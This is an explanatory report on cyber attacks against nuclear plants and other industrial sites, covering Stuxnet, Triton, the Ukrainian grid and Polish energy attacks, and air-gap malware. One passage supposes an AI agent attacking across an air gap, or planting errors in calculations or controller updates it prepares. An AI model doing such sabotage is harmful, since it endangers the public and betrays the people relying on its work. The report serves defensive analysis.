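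Hatch is the strongest evidence in the table that an action on an office network can shut down a reactor. An ordinary restart of a computer on the office network tripped a reactor at full power, and an intruder with control of that computer might have been able to cause the same restart. Davis-Besse had a similar network path, but the worm only blocked monitoring. The Hatch event is not evidence that an intruder could have stopped the backup pumps, which started automatically when the water level fell.

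### Gundremmingen: old malware near the fuel-handling equipment

In April 2016 staff at Gundremmingen, a nuclear plant in Bavaria, found malware on a computer system. The operator, RWE, said the system was part of the machine that loads fuel into the reactor and handled "data processing and visualisation", according to ITPro's *German nuclear power plant finds malware on its systems*. Reuters' *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says* (2016) reported that the plant had retrofitted the system in 2008.

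Staff at a German nuclear plant found malware while preparing to upgrade the control systems of Block B, a reactor already shut down for scheduled maintenance, according to the BBC's *German nuclear plant hit by computer viruses*. The malware included Conficker, a worm from 2008, and Ramnit, a program from 2010 that criminals use to steal data. Staff also found malware on 18 USB sticks used with office computers. After discovering the infection, they checked more than 1,000 computers. RWE said the malware had not infected any system directly involved in controlling the reactors.

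Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), which draws on public reports, makes the event sound more serious by describing malware on 18 "systems" and a two-day shutdown to remove it. Both details conflict with reports from the time, in which 18 is the number of USB sticks and Block B was already offline. Those earlier reports are the better source because they quote the operator directly.

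Idaho's analysis also lists 22 attack techniques for the incident, including suppressing alarms and manipulating controls. However, its timeline describes a generic Conficker attack, so the list does not show that any of these techniques were used at Gundremmingen.

How the malware got in is also uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory considers a USB stick the most likely route and wrote that plant officials suspected someone had brought the malware in by accident. ITPro reported at the time that the route was unknown.

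RWE credited the plant's isolation from the internet with preventing the malware from activating, updating itself or stealing data. This argument is weaker for Conficker than for Ramnit. Idaho National Laboratory notes that in 2009 a group of security researchers shut down the internet addresses that Conficker used to receive instructions. Seven years later, the worm would have received no instructions even on a connected computer.

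Nobody has published the date of the infection. Green members of the Bavarian parliament asked for it in a motion, *Bericht über die IT-Sicherheit im AKW Gundremmingen* (Magerl, Mütze and Steinberger, 2016), and asked why the plant had found the malware only during its maintenance outage. Both programs were years old, so they could have been there for a long time. Isolation limited what the malware could do, but it may also have made the infection easier to overlook, because malware that cannot contact its controllers produces fewer signs of trouble.

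### Four intrusions that stopped at the office

The remaining cases in the table involved deliberate intrusions or data theft, but no official account describes access to reactor controls. People often cite these cases alongside Hatch or Browns Ferry as if they had all reached equally far into plant systems.

Monju was a prototype reactor in Japan, cooled by liquid sodium and run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. In January 2014 the agency found that malware had entered a computer in the control room through an update to a video-playing program. Staff used the computer for paperwork, and it held more than 42,000 emails along with training records. It did not control the reactor, which was not operating.

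In December 2014, attackers tried to extort Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's nuclear plants. They published plant drawings, manuals and employees' personal details online, and demanded that the company shut three reactors by Christmas. The company kept the reactors running, saying that its control systems were separate and that the leaked documents did not threaten safety. In March 2015, South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea and said the attackers had sent thousands of emails carrying malware to the company's staff.

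In 2017, American newspapers reporting on a government warning to energy companies identified Wolf Creek, a single-reactor plant in Kansas, as a hacking target. The operator said the intrusion had not affected operations and that its plant network was separate from its corporate one. In March 2022, the US Department of Justice published charges against three officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, over a wider campaign against energy companies. According to the department, the hackers used deceptive emails to break into Wolf Creek's business network, whose computers had no direct connection to industrial control equipment.

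Prosecutors said the wider campaign sought lasting access that would let the Russian government disrupt energy systems if it chose to, which makes the Wolf Creek intrusion more worrying than ordinary data theft. But the attackers had not reached the equipment they would have needed to cause disruption at this plant.

The first official statement about malware at the Kudankulam plant in southern India was misleading. On 29 October 2019, the plant dismissed reports of a cyber attack as false and said an attack on its control systems was impossible. The next day its owner, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed that malware had infected a computer. India's national cyber response team had told the company about it on 4 September. The computer was on an internet-connected administrative network, which the company said was isolated from the plant's critical internal network. Outside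 researchers linked the malware to North Korean hackers.

A more recent intrusion affected a nuclear agency rather than a power plant. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy confirmed that hackers had exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to reach some of its systems. The affected organisations included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department said the attack had reached very few systems.

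### How much the record can support

These cases can't show how often cyber incidents happen at nuclear plants, because outsiders learn about them unevenly and often late. At Davis-Besse, the industry circulated a private advisory in March 2003, two months after the worm infected the plant. A FirstEnergy official emailed the NRC about it in April, according to Poulsen. The news site SecurityFocus made the infection public in August, and the NRC issued its notice at the end of that month. An NRC spokesman told CBS News, "We heard about it through the grapevine."

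FirstEnergy had not broken the NRC's rules. Markey asked why the notice had taken seven months, and whether other plants had suffered infections or hacking attempts in the previous five years. The current US rules on cyber security and on reporting cyber events came later.

The list may also overrepresent disruptive faults, because they are much more visible than other incidents. When a reactor trips, the plant has to tell the regulator, and the loss of electricity is hard to hide. Malware that quietly copies documents, or an intruder who waits on a network without changing anything, may leave no public record.

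Undisclosed infections were not necessarily serious. The BBC reported that after the Gundremmingen discovery, Mikko Hypponen, then chief research officer at the security company F-Secure, said viruses often infected power plants and other critical infrastructure but did little damage. Common malware spreads indiscriminately, so a program written to steal bank passwords can end up on a fuel-loading machine. Counting such infections as attempted sabotage would overstate how many people are trying to damage reactors.

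Most of the confirmed cases provide little evidence about how well a plant would withstand deliberate sabotage. Slammer spread to random targets, and official accounts describe the disruptions at Browns Ferry and Hatch as accidents. The intruders at Wolf Creek may have wanted the ability to cause disruption, but they did not get far enough to test the plant's defences. All eight cases also happened before AI agents could carry out long computer tasks on their own.

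The shutdowns at Browns Ferry and Hatch provide some evidence about physical protection. At both plants, ordinary equipment failed, but the safety systems worked and no radioactivity was released. However, neither fault interfered with the safety systems, as a capable saboteur might try to do. Stuxnet, the best-known malware built to damage nuclear equipment, targeted uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran, not a power reactor.

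## How does malware reach computers that have no network connection?

An air-gapped plant has no network connection to the outside, but it still needs software updates, spare parts and people to install them, and malware can come in with any of these.

The simplest carrier is a USB stick, which is probably how malware got into Gundremmingen. A maintenance laptop can be more dangerous, because technicians connect it directly to otherwise isolated controllers to load programs, and the controllers accept what it sends. Many of these laptops belong to contractors, who take them from one customer's site to the next. A product can also arrive already infected if someone has tampered with the equipment in transit or with the software on the supplier's computers. An infected update, like the one for the video player at Monju, would also reach an isolated computer if someone carried it in and installed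 it.

### What attackers have used

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 publicly known malware toolkits built to work across an air gap. All attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut or autorun files, which can start a program without the user choosing to run it.

Most of the toolkits work in roughly the same way. The attacker infects an internet-connected computer, often by email. When someone plugs a USB stick into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the stick, which an unsuspecting employee later plugs into a computer on the isolated network. There the malware collects files and hides them on the stick. When the stick is plugged back into the first computer, the malware sends the files to the attacker over the internet. A few toolkits involved no online computer, and ESET concluded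 that in those cases the attackers had a helper on site who prepared the stick and collected the data.

All 17 toolkits were built for spying, although ESET found sabotage functions in at least one. The review counts toolkits, not attacks, so it doesn't measure how often isolated networks are infected. It also covers only malware with a hidden way of communicating across the gap, which excludes common worms that arrive by accident and devices altered at the factory that never need to report back. Such toolkits are also hard to discover, because security companies find new malware through reports from their customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. Several of the toolkits were active for years before anyone exposed them.

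TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how an espionage group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from isolated government systems.

In laboratory experiments, Mordechai Guri and his team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have shown many ways for an infected computer to leak data without a network, for example through fan noise, a blinking indicator light or radio waves from a cable. ESET found no publicly analysed case of an attacker using such a method. These techniques mostly help spies get data out. Someone still has to get the malware in first, and a saboteur may not need any data back.

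### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The best-documented sabotage across an air gap took place at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium. Its centrifuges separate uranium atoms by weight to increase the share that can be used as fuel or, at much higher enrichment, in a bomb. Natanz has no reactor, so the sabotage is evidence that malware can reach isolated controllers and damage machinery, but not that it can cause a reactor accident.

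Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, had at least two very different versions. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues traced the earliest known version to November 2007 and found signs of development two years before that. That version spread only through the project files in which engineers keep controller programs. Langner, a German control-system specialist who spent three years analysing the malware, concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that someone must have put it on an engineer's laptop or handed over an infected file on a USB stick.

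The 2009 version of Stuxnet could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Langner suggests that the attackers may have lost direct access to the people who had carried the first version. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected between June 2009 and May 2010. At one of them, the same USB stick went into three computers. All these infections began outside Natanz, according to Virus Bulletin (2014). The worm therefore probably reached the plant through its contractors, whose staff unknowingly brought in an infected laptop or USB stick.

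Who first delivered the malware is still disputed. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that a Dutch engineer, recruited by his country's intelligence service, had brought it into the complex in 2007. The newspaper spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). It had already reported a Dutch role in 2019, but the suspected carrier then was an Iranian engineer.

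One of the newspaper's sources said the malware was on a water pump that the Dutchman installed. Langner replied that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet" (SecurityWeek, *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*). His objection doesn't rule out the story, because a computer or software supplied with the pump could have carried the malware. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the question.

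In another case, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged Turkish power supplies for centrifuge motors before they reached the pilot plant at Natanz, causing limited damage. Iran bought much of its equipment through smugglers, which made it hard to check where a part had been.

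### What the operators saw

Each centrifuge contains a tall, fragile rotor that spins uranium gas at very high speed. Natanz ran its centrifuges in linked groups of 164, called cascades. Stuxnet's two versions strained the rotors in different ways.

The early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of the system that protected the cascades from faults. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so the control-room screens and automatic alarms showed nothing wrong. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, which raised the pressure. The plant's own control program kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) noted that the attack affected six of the 18 cascades in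 a module, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

The later version changed the rotors' speed. It set the motors to speed up from about 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600, close to the most the aluminium rotors could withstand, and ended the attack after 15 minutes. About a month later it set them to slow almost to a stop and then return to full speed, which took 50 minutes. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds, and they can break each time they do.

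Langner found that this second attack suspended the normal control program. Unlike the first, it did not replay recorded readings, although popular accounts often say that it did. Any screen that took its data from the controller would have gone on showing the last stored speed, which looked right because rotor speed is normally constant. Langner thought that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protectors.

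In both attacks, the screens depended on controllers that the malware had taken over. A gauge with its own sensor and wire, like those in many older reactor control rooms, would have shown the real value.

### How many centrifuges broke

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged in November 2010 that software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated the number at about 1,000. They compared the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports and found that Iran had replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak of 8,692 centrifuges.

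The inspection reports don't give a cause for the centrifuge losses. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke without any malware, at a rate of up to 10% a year according to officials close to the IAEA. A badly made batch could also explain the losses, although Albright and colleagues thought it odd that faulty machines would have run for so long before failing. They could not confirm that the plant used the makes of motor power supply that Stuxnet searched for. In a February 2011 follow-up, they were more confident and called Stuxnet's effect "significant", as Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported.

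Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the 2009 version may even have helped Iran in the end. However many machines broke, Iran kept enriching uranium. Its stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

Langner estimated that the attack delayed Iran's programme by about two years, and he believed the attackers wanted only moderate damage. In mid-2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in storage, so breaking every running machine at once would have revealed the sabotage without ending the programme. The code gives his view some support, because the early version monitored the centrifuges closely enough to stop before a catastrophe. But an attack that partly failed would also have broken only a small number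 of centrifuges.

### The spread abroad, and the Russian report

By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. In Langner's account, contractors carried the malware to their other customers, where it infected other contractors' laptops. Some of those companies had VPN links between distant offices, through which it reached other continents. Langner showed that, contrary to a popular story, an engineer's laptop could not have caught Stuxnet from a controller at Natanz and released it onto the internet, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spread.

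Stuxnet may also have reached a Russian nuclear plant. In November 2013 Eugene Kaspersky, who founded the Russian security company Kaspersky, said that the plant's isolated internal network had been "badly infected". iTnews' *Stuxnet infected Russian nuclear plant* reported that a USB device had carried the malware in.

Kaspersky's claim that Stuxnet infected a Russian nuclear plant is thinly sourced. He made it while answering questions after a speech in Australia, and his source was a friend who worked at the plant. He named neither the friend nor the plant, and The Register's *Stuxnet infected Russian nuke power plant* (2013) noted that he gave no date beyond the "Stuxnet time". Cluley wrote in *Stuxnet “badly infected” Russian nuclear plant, claims Kaspersky* that nobody could independently verify the claim. Unlike the eight cases in the previous section, it has no official confirmation.

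The infection is quite believable, since Stuxnet reached thousands of organisations its makers had not targeted. Damage to a reactor is much less believable. The Register wrote that the malware had caused "chaos" at the plant, and Cluley imagined a very serious incident, but Kaspersky described only an infection. Stuxnet altered controllers only where it found equipment arranged like the cascades at Natanz, so on a power plant's computers it would most likely have copied itself without affecting the machinery.

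### What the attack required

Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers, plus testers and managers, spent about six months on the later version. The developers would have needed the plant's design documents and a test installation with the same controllers. They also used digital certificates stolen from two companies, which made their software look legitimate to Windows.

Langner thought the test installation must have gone much further and included a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because a rotor behaves differently when it is empty. The early version also required exact knowledge of the plant's valves and pressure sensors. *De Volkskrant* reported a development cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, but security researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the figure.

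Langner did not conclude that only states could carry out such attacks. He estimated that more than half of the development cost had gone into hiding the sabotage, which an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could save. Stuxnet had also shown others how to take over a controller, mostly by using the controller's normal features. Natanz was unique, but ordinary power stations and chemical plants buy standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows one site knows much about others. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reports that someone has reconstructed Stuxnet's code with AI's help, which makes it easier to study.

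These arguments apply only partly to a nuclear power plant. Langner expected copycats to attack many easy targets at once, because disabling a single power station hardly affects the grid. He thought a sophisticated attack on one high-value American site was unlikely in peacetime. Knowledge from other sites is also less useful at older nuclear plants with customised controls. His case is more convincing for crude disruption of standard equipment, such as a turbine's controls, than for slow, hidden damage, which would still require inside knowledge and realistic testing that better software alone can't provide.

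### What an AI agent loses at an air gap

An AI agent that attacks a computer over a network tries something, reads the result and chooses the next step. Across an air gap, no results come back, so the agent has to plan the whole attack in advance or rely on people to carry messages back and forth.

McDonald and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet's makers had made the early version autonomous because the target network was isolated. New code could reach the inner computers only if someone brought it in on a USB stick, and the infected machines then passed it to one another. In August 2010 Iran blocked the connection to the attackers' servers, and Langner wrote that the malware was on its own from then on. Its makers could not switch off the code in controllers it had already infected.

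An attack that follows a fixed plan can fail if the plant changes. Iran changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades over the years, which would have made the pressure attack useless, according to Langner. An agent with a live connection might have noticed the change and adjusted.

Carrying data by hand is a slow substitute for a network connection. About half of the toolkits in ESET's review could only send data out, so their users could not send new instructions. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as copying certain types of file. In Symantec's data, a new build of Stuxnet took 19 days on average to infect its first computer, which was at an outside organisation, not at Natanz. At that pace, an AI agent that needed dozens of attempts could spend years on them.

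Malware can still react to what it finds on an isolated network. An early version of Stuxnet waited, for about a month if necessary, until the centrifuge cascades were running steadily, then monitored the pressure during the attack, all according to rules its makers had written beforehand. A small AI model carried in with the malware could make more flexible choices, but the plant's own computers would limit how well it ran, and the strongest models need data-centre hardware.

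A one-way gateway gives an intruder slightly more information than a complete air gap does. An agent on the office network could watch the plant readings that the gateway copies out. These might show whether a program someone had carried in was working, but the agent still could not correct the program.

An AI agent could also do harm without getting any program across the air gap. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported the discovery of Fast16, malware from 2005 that tampered with software for high-precision calculations. It was probably meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme, according to *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear* (Fountain, 2026). An engineer who trusts a falsified result may take it into an isolated plant as a design or a setting. An AI agent that prepares such calculations or controller updates on the office network could introduce an error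 in the same way, on purpose or by mistake, and could not see what happened next.

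## How do attackers cross from office networks to plant networks in other industries?

Many industrial sites have no air gap, so an attacker who gets into the office network can look for a connection to the plant network and use it. Several such intrusions outside nuclear power have stopped or damaged equipment. Government agencies and incident responders have published detailed accounts of most of them. The table also includes cases where the malware never reached the controllers.

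| Case | Way in | Link to the plant network | Time inside | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Infected email attachments | Remote access from the office, with stolen logins | Six months or more | About 225,000 customers lost power | Within hours, by hand |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Corporate network | Unclear | Unclear | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
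| German steel mill, reported in 2014 | Deceptive emails | Unclear | Unclear | Massive damage | Unclear |
| Saudi refinery (Triton), 2017 | Badly configured firewall | Buffer zone between office and plant | About three months, or up to three years | Two automatic shutdowns | 7 and 10 days |
| US gas compression facility, reported in 2020 | Link in a deceptive email | Poorly separated networks | Unclear | Deliberate shutdown | About two days |
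| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stolen remote-access password | None: the malware stayed in office systems | About a week | Deliberate shutdown | About five days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote-access device open to the internet | The same device | Three weeks at some sites | None: generation continued | Unclear |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Remote-access accounts | None needed for the attempted data-wiping | Months | None: security software blocked the malware | Not needed |
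| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | A wind farm | Grid operator's private mobile network | 11 days | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short outage |

### Ukraine: remote access with stolen logins

The power cuts in Ukraine on 23 December 2015 were the first publicly acknowledged to result from a cyber attack, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS trains security staff, and E-ISAC shares threat information among North American electricity companies.

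The attackers emailed Word and Excel files to office staff at three regional electricity companies. When someone opened a file, a pop-up encouraged them to turn on macros, small programs stored inside documents. Turning on the macros installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. The attackers then stole employees' logins. All this took place on the office networks, but the companies also had VPN links into their control networks, apparently protected only by a password. The attackers could use the stolen logins to connect through these links as employees.

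The attackers had probably been inside the three companies' networks for more than six months before the outage. Each company used different control software, and the attackers learned to operate all of it. They then took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at at least 27 substations. They also corrupted the devices that pass commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. SANS and E-ISAC stressed that malware had not caused the outage by itself, because the attackers had used the companies' own controls.

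The official US account is more cautious about how the attackers got in. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cyber security agency CISA, draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves and did not know whether BlackEnergy had played any part. They were more confident about the last step, in which several people operated the breakers remotely. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

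Staff restored power within one to six hours by travelling to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, according to the university course material OT Security Notes (2026). Repairing the computer systems took months.

On 17 December 2016, attackers cut power again, this time at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory describes the same general route in both years, from corporate networks to control networks. But in 2016 the attackers used malware called Industroyer, which could send commands in the message formats that grid equipment uses, so nobody had to click through the operators' screens. Dragos, an industrial security company, calls the malware CRASHOVERRIDE. Its report *CRASHOVERRIDE* concluded that the malware's makers had designed it for reuse against other countries' grids.

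This greater automation did not cause a larger blackout. OT Security Notes reports a loss of about 200 megawatts, a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for an hour. The grid company could still close the breakers that the attackers' software opened.

### Triton: from the office to the safety controllers

The 2017 attack on Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery and petrochemical company, went deeper than the Ukrainian attacks. It reached the safety controllers, which shut the process down when conditions become dangerous, much like a reactor's trip system.

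According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the attackers got into the office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. They stole administrators' logins. Around 29 May they used a server that stores plant data to reach an engineering workstation, from which they could reach the safety controllers.

The company had a buffer zone between its office and plant networks, but the attackers got through it. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reported that Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, said the plant had a secure design "on paper" but insecure firewall settings in the buffer zone.

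The malware, called Triton, altered the software in the controllers' memory. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says the malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. If the plant had then entered a dangerous state, the controllers might not have shut it down. Gutmanis said the worst outcome would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

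Instead, the malware caused two shutdowns that the attackers probably did not want. On 2 June one controller stopped, taking the refinery offline for a week. On 4 August six controllers shut the plant down again, this time for 10 days, losing about $938,000 in revenue. (Dark Reading dates the second shutdown to 7 August.) Each controller has several processors that check one another's programs. In August the check failed, and the controllers put the plant into a safe state. The FBI attributes this to bugs in the malware.

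The safety system therefore did its job, but the attackers' mistakes helped. Without those bugs, the attackers could have kept control of the system while the plant ran normally, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to look for them.

After the June shutdown, the company missed a chance to find the intruders. Gutmanis said that the controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had blamed a mechanical fault. Schneider disputed this, saying that the company had removed the processors and sent them to a laboratory without suspecting an attack, and that cutting their power had erased the memory that might have held evidence. Either way, the attackers had two more months to work. The company's antivirus software had also flagged a password-stealing tool.

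Rob Lee, who founded Dragos, told Dark Reading that the attackers had been inside since 2014. This is compatible with Idaho's account, which gives May 2017 as the latest possible date of entry. The FBI reported that the attackers later broke into a file server again to learn how the company had responded. The US government has blamed a Russian state research institute and charged one of its employees.

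### The German steel mill

The steel mill is the only case in the table with severe physical damage, and it has the weakest documentation. Nearly everything known about it comes from a few sentences in *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014), the annual report of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

The BSI wrote that attackers used targeted emails and other deception to enter the mill's office network, then worked their way into the production networks. Individual control components and whole installations failed more and more often. As a result, staff could not shut down a blast furnace normally, and the plant suffered massive damage. The BSI judged that the attackers knew a great deal about the industrial controls and production processes.

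The BSI report leaves out how the two networks were connected, how long the attackers were inside and whether they meant to damage the furnace. The German government never named the mill, according to *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, a summary by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, a longer case study by Lee, Assante and Conway, takes its details of the incident from the same BSI report, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

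The case is good evidence that an intrusion that begins in an office can end in physical damage. But the attackers may have caused the damage by disrupting systems they did not fully understand. If so, the damage at the mill was closer to an industrial accident than to the carefully planned sabotage at Natanz.

### Poland: a way in through another company's network

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and two plants that produce both electricity and heat. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, covers the wind and solar farms and the larger of the two plants.

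Each wind or solar farm had a device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. It was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. Many of the sites had divided their networks into zones, but the attackers controlled the device that enforced the divisions, so they could reach every zone. They damaged the controllers that communicate with the regional grid operators. The operators lost contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating electricity. CERT Polska reported that even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

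The larger heating plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Someone had been exploring its computers since at least March 2025, with a particular interest in industrial control systems. In December an attacker tried to wipe data across the company's network, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker did both.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, took investigators more than three months to reconstruct. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces an unusual route:

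1. The attackers broke into a wind farm through its VPN device.
2. The wind farm had a mobile router for exchanging data with the regional grid operator. The router's SIM card gave access to a private mobile network that the grid operator managed.
3. The heating plant had a controller on the same private network, also for communicating with the grid operator. The network let any device contact any other, so the attackers could find the controller from the wind farm.
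4. The controller still had its default password, and it was also connected to the plant's control network.

As a precaution, the grid operator required its messages to reach the wind farm's control unit over a serial link, a simple cable connection that limits what can pass. But the router had a second port, used for administration, that was connected to the wind farm's ordinary network, and the grid operator had set no requirements for that port.

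CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to enter a plant through a private mobile network. It did not depend on the plant's office network, so even a perfect barrier between office and plant would not have stopped it. Investigators first suspected that the controller was exposed to the internet but ruled this out, so a search for internet-exposed equipment would not have found it either.

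The attackers explored the heating plant from 18 December, including on a Sunday and Christmas Day. On the morning of 29 December, they stopped several controllers and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still active on the network, but did not notice them. The staff reset the controllers and loaded saved copies of their programs. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity.

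The reset also deleted the controllers' logs. Contractors were working at the plant that day, and the company at first assumed they had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the other attacks.

Some of the sabotage was at least partly automated. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged devices in the order of their network addresses, and when one attempt failed, they skipped the later addresses in that part of the network. At the heating plant, they failed to connect to some motor drives, probably because they had not explored the network fully. An AI agent that could read the error and try something else might have overcome both problems, but it would still have needed the private mobile network to reach the heating plant.

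Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Center 16 of Russia's FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos favoured a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). The United States charged three Center 16 officers over the intrusion at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant, which reached only the office network. If CERT Polska is right, the same unit has since stopped a turbine at another kind of power station.

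### How an attack can stop a plant without reaching its controllers

Companies sometimes shut down a plant themselves even when the attacker cannot control its equipment. At a US facility that compresses natural gas for a pipeline, an attacker crossed from the office network to the plant network and ran ordinary ransomware on both. CISA's *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations* (2020) says that the attacker sent an employee a deceptive link and was able to cross because the networks were poorly separated.

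The ransomware affected only Windows computers, including the operators' screens and the servers that collect readings. It did not affect the PLCs that run the machinery. The operators lost some of their view of the process but kept control of it. They decided to shut the facility down, which took four hours. Compression facilities elsewhere on the pipeline, which the malware had not reached, also had to stop because the pipeline could not operate without the affected site. The whole pipeline was down for about two days while the company replaced equipment and loaded saved configurations.

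The company's emergency plan did not cover cyber attacks, so staff had to decide for themselves how serious the attack was. Dragos' *Assessment of Ransomware Event at U.S. Pipeline Operator* found no evidence that the attackers had specifically targeted the control systems, so they may have stopped a pipeline without intending to.

The ransomware that hit Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 infected only office systems. Criminals had used a stolen password to log in to an old VPN account that had no second login check. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate in June 2021 that this was to keep the malware from spreading to the control systems. The pipeline restarted after about five days, but by then panic buying had emptied many petrol stations.

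Colonial's decision to shut down made sense because the company could not yet tell how far the attackers had got. A company with a one-way gateway would have more reason to keep running, since it would know that attackers could not use the office network to reach the plant network. Isolation can therefore prevent precautionary shutdowns as well as intrusions. Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power relied on this reasoning in 2014, when it kept its reactors running despite attackers' threats.

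An attack that only disables office systems can also lead to a plant shutdown. Plants need these systems to schedule deliveries, bill customers and keep required records, so a long outage can make normal operation impractical. News that a cyber attack shut down a plant is therefore weak evidence that anyone took control of its machinery.

### How often are the networks joined?

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 25 May 2011, Sean McGurk, a cyber security official at the Department of Homeland Security, described hundreds of assessments of private companies. He said that "in no case have we ever found" a control network separated from the company's business network. The two networks had an average of 11 direct connections between them, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

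McGurk did not say how the department had chosen the companies or whether they included any nuclear plants, and they were not a random sample of industrial sites. His average also does not measure how well the companies protected the connections, so a link behind a strict firewall could count the same as one that anybody with a password could use. The figure suggests that complete separation was rare among the companies his department assessed, but it is 15 years old and cannot show how common such links are in 2026.

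More recent evidence covers only one type of connection, private mobile networks. For its August 2026 report, CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use these networks and found that the setting that let the attackers move between devices was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in many other countries. It gave no percentage, and its findings don't show how many plants have such a network, because it surveyed only organisations that already used one.

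Figures from security companies need even more caution, because these companies sell protection against the problem they are measuring. Their clients are also unusual, since sites without a connection into the plant have less reason to call in investigators. A company that calls them in after an intrusion into its plant must have had some route into it, so nearly every such investigation will find a connection.

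Many incidents never reach investigators. In its 2014 report, the BSI cited a study of industrial espionage in which companies brought in outside experts or government bodies in only about a quarter of incidents and went to the police or prosecutors in 5%. German companies had no general duty to report serious incidents to the BSI at the time. The number of known crossings is therefore probably below the real number, even if security companies' figures overstate the share of connected plants.

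### What carries over to nuclear plants

The Ukrainian route would not work against equipment behind a one-way gateway, and a gateway would also have kept the ransomware at the gas facility out of the plant network. A US reactor that follows the NRC's guide has this protection around its two innermost levels. The Ukrainian case is more relevant to plants in countries that allow two-way remote access, and to any equipment an owner leaves outside the protected levels.

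The Polish case is harder to dismiss, because the attackers used a link that served another organisation. Davis-Besse had a similar weakness in 2003, when the worm entered through a contractor's line that connected behind the firewall. Nuclear plants also exchange data with grid operators and suppliers. Isolation rules help only if they cover all of these links, including those nobody thinks of as outside connections.

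The group behind Triton was willing to tamper with equipment that protects human life, and it could reprogram digital safety controllers once it reached them. Similar malware would threaten digital trip systems but not hardwired relays. The FBI advises keeping safety systems on isolated networks and sending data out of them through one-way gateways, which is close to what the NRC's guide already describes.

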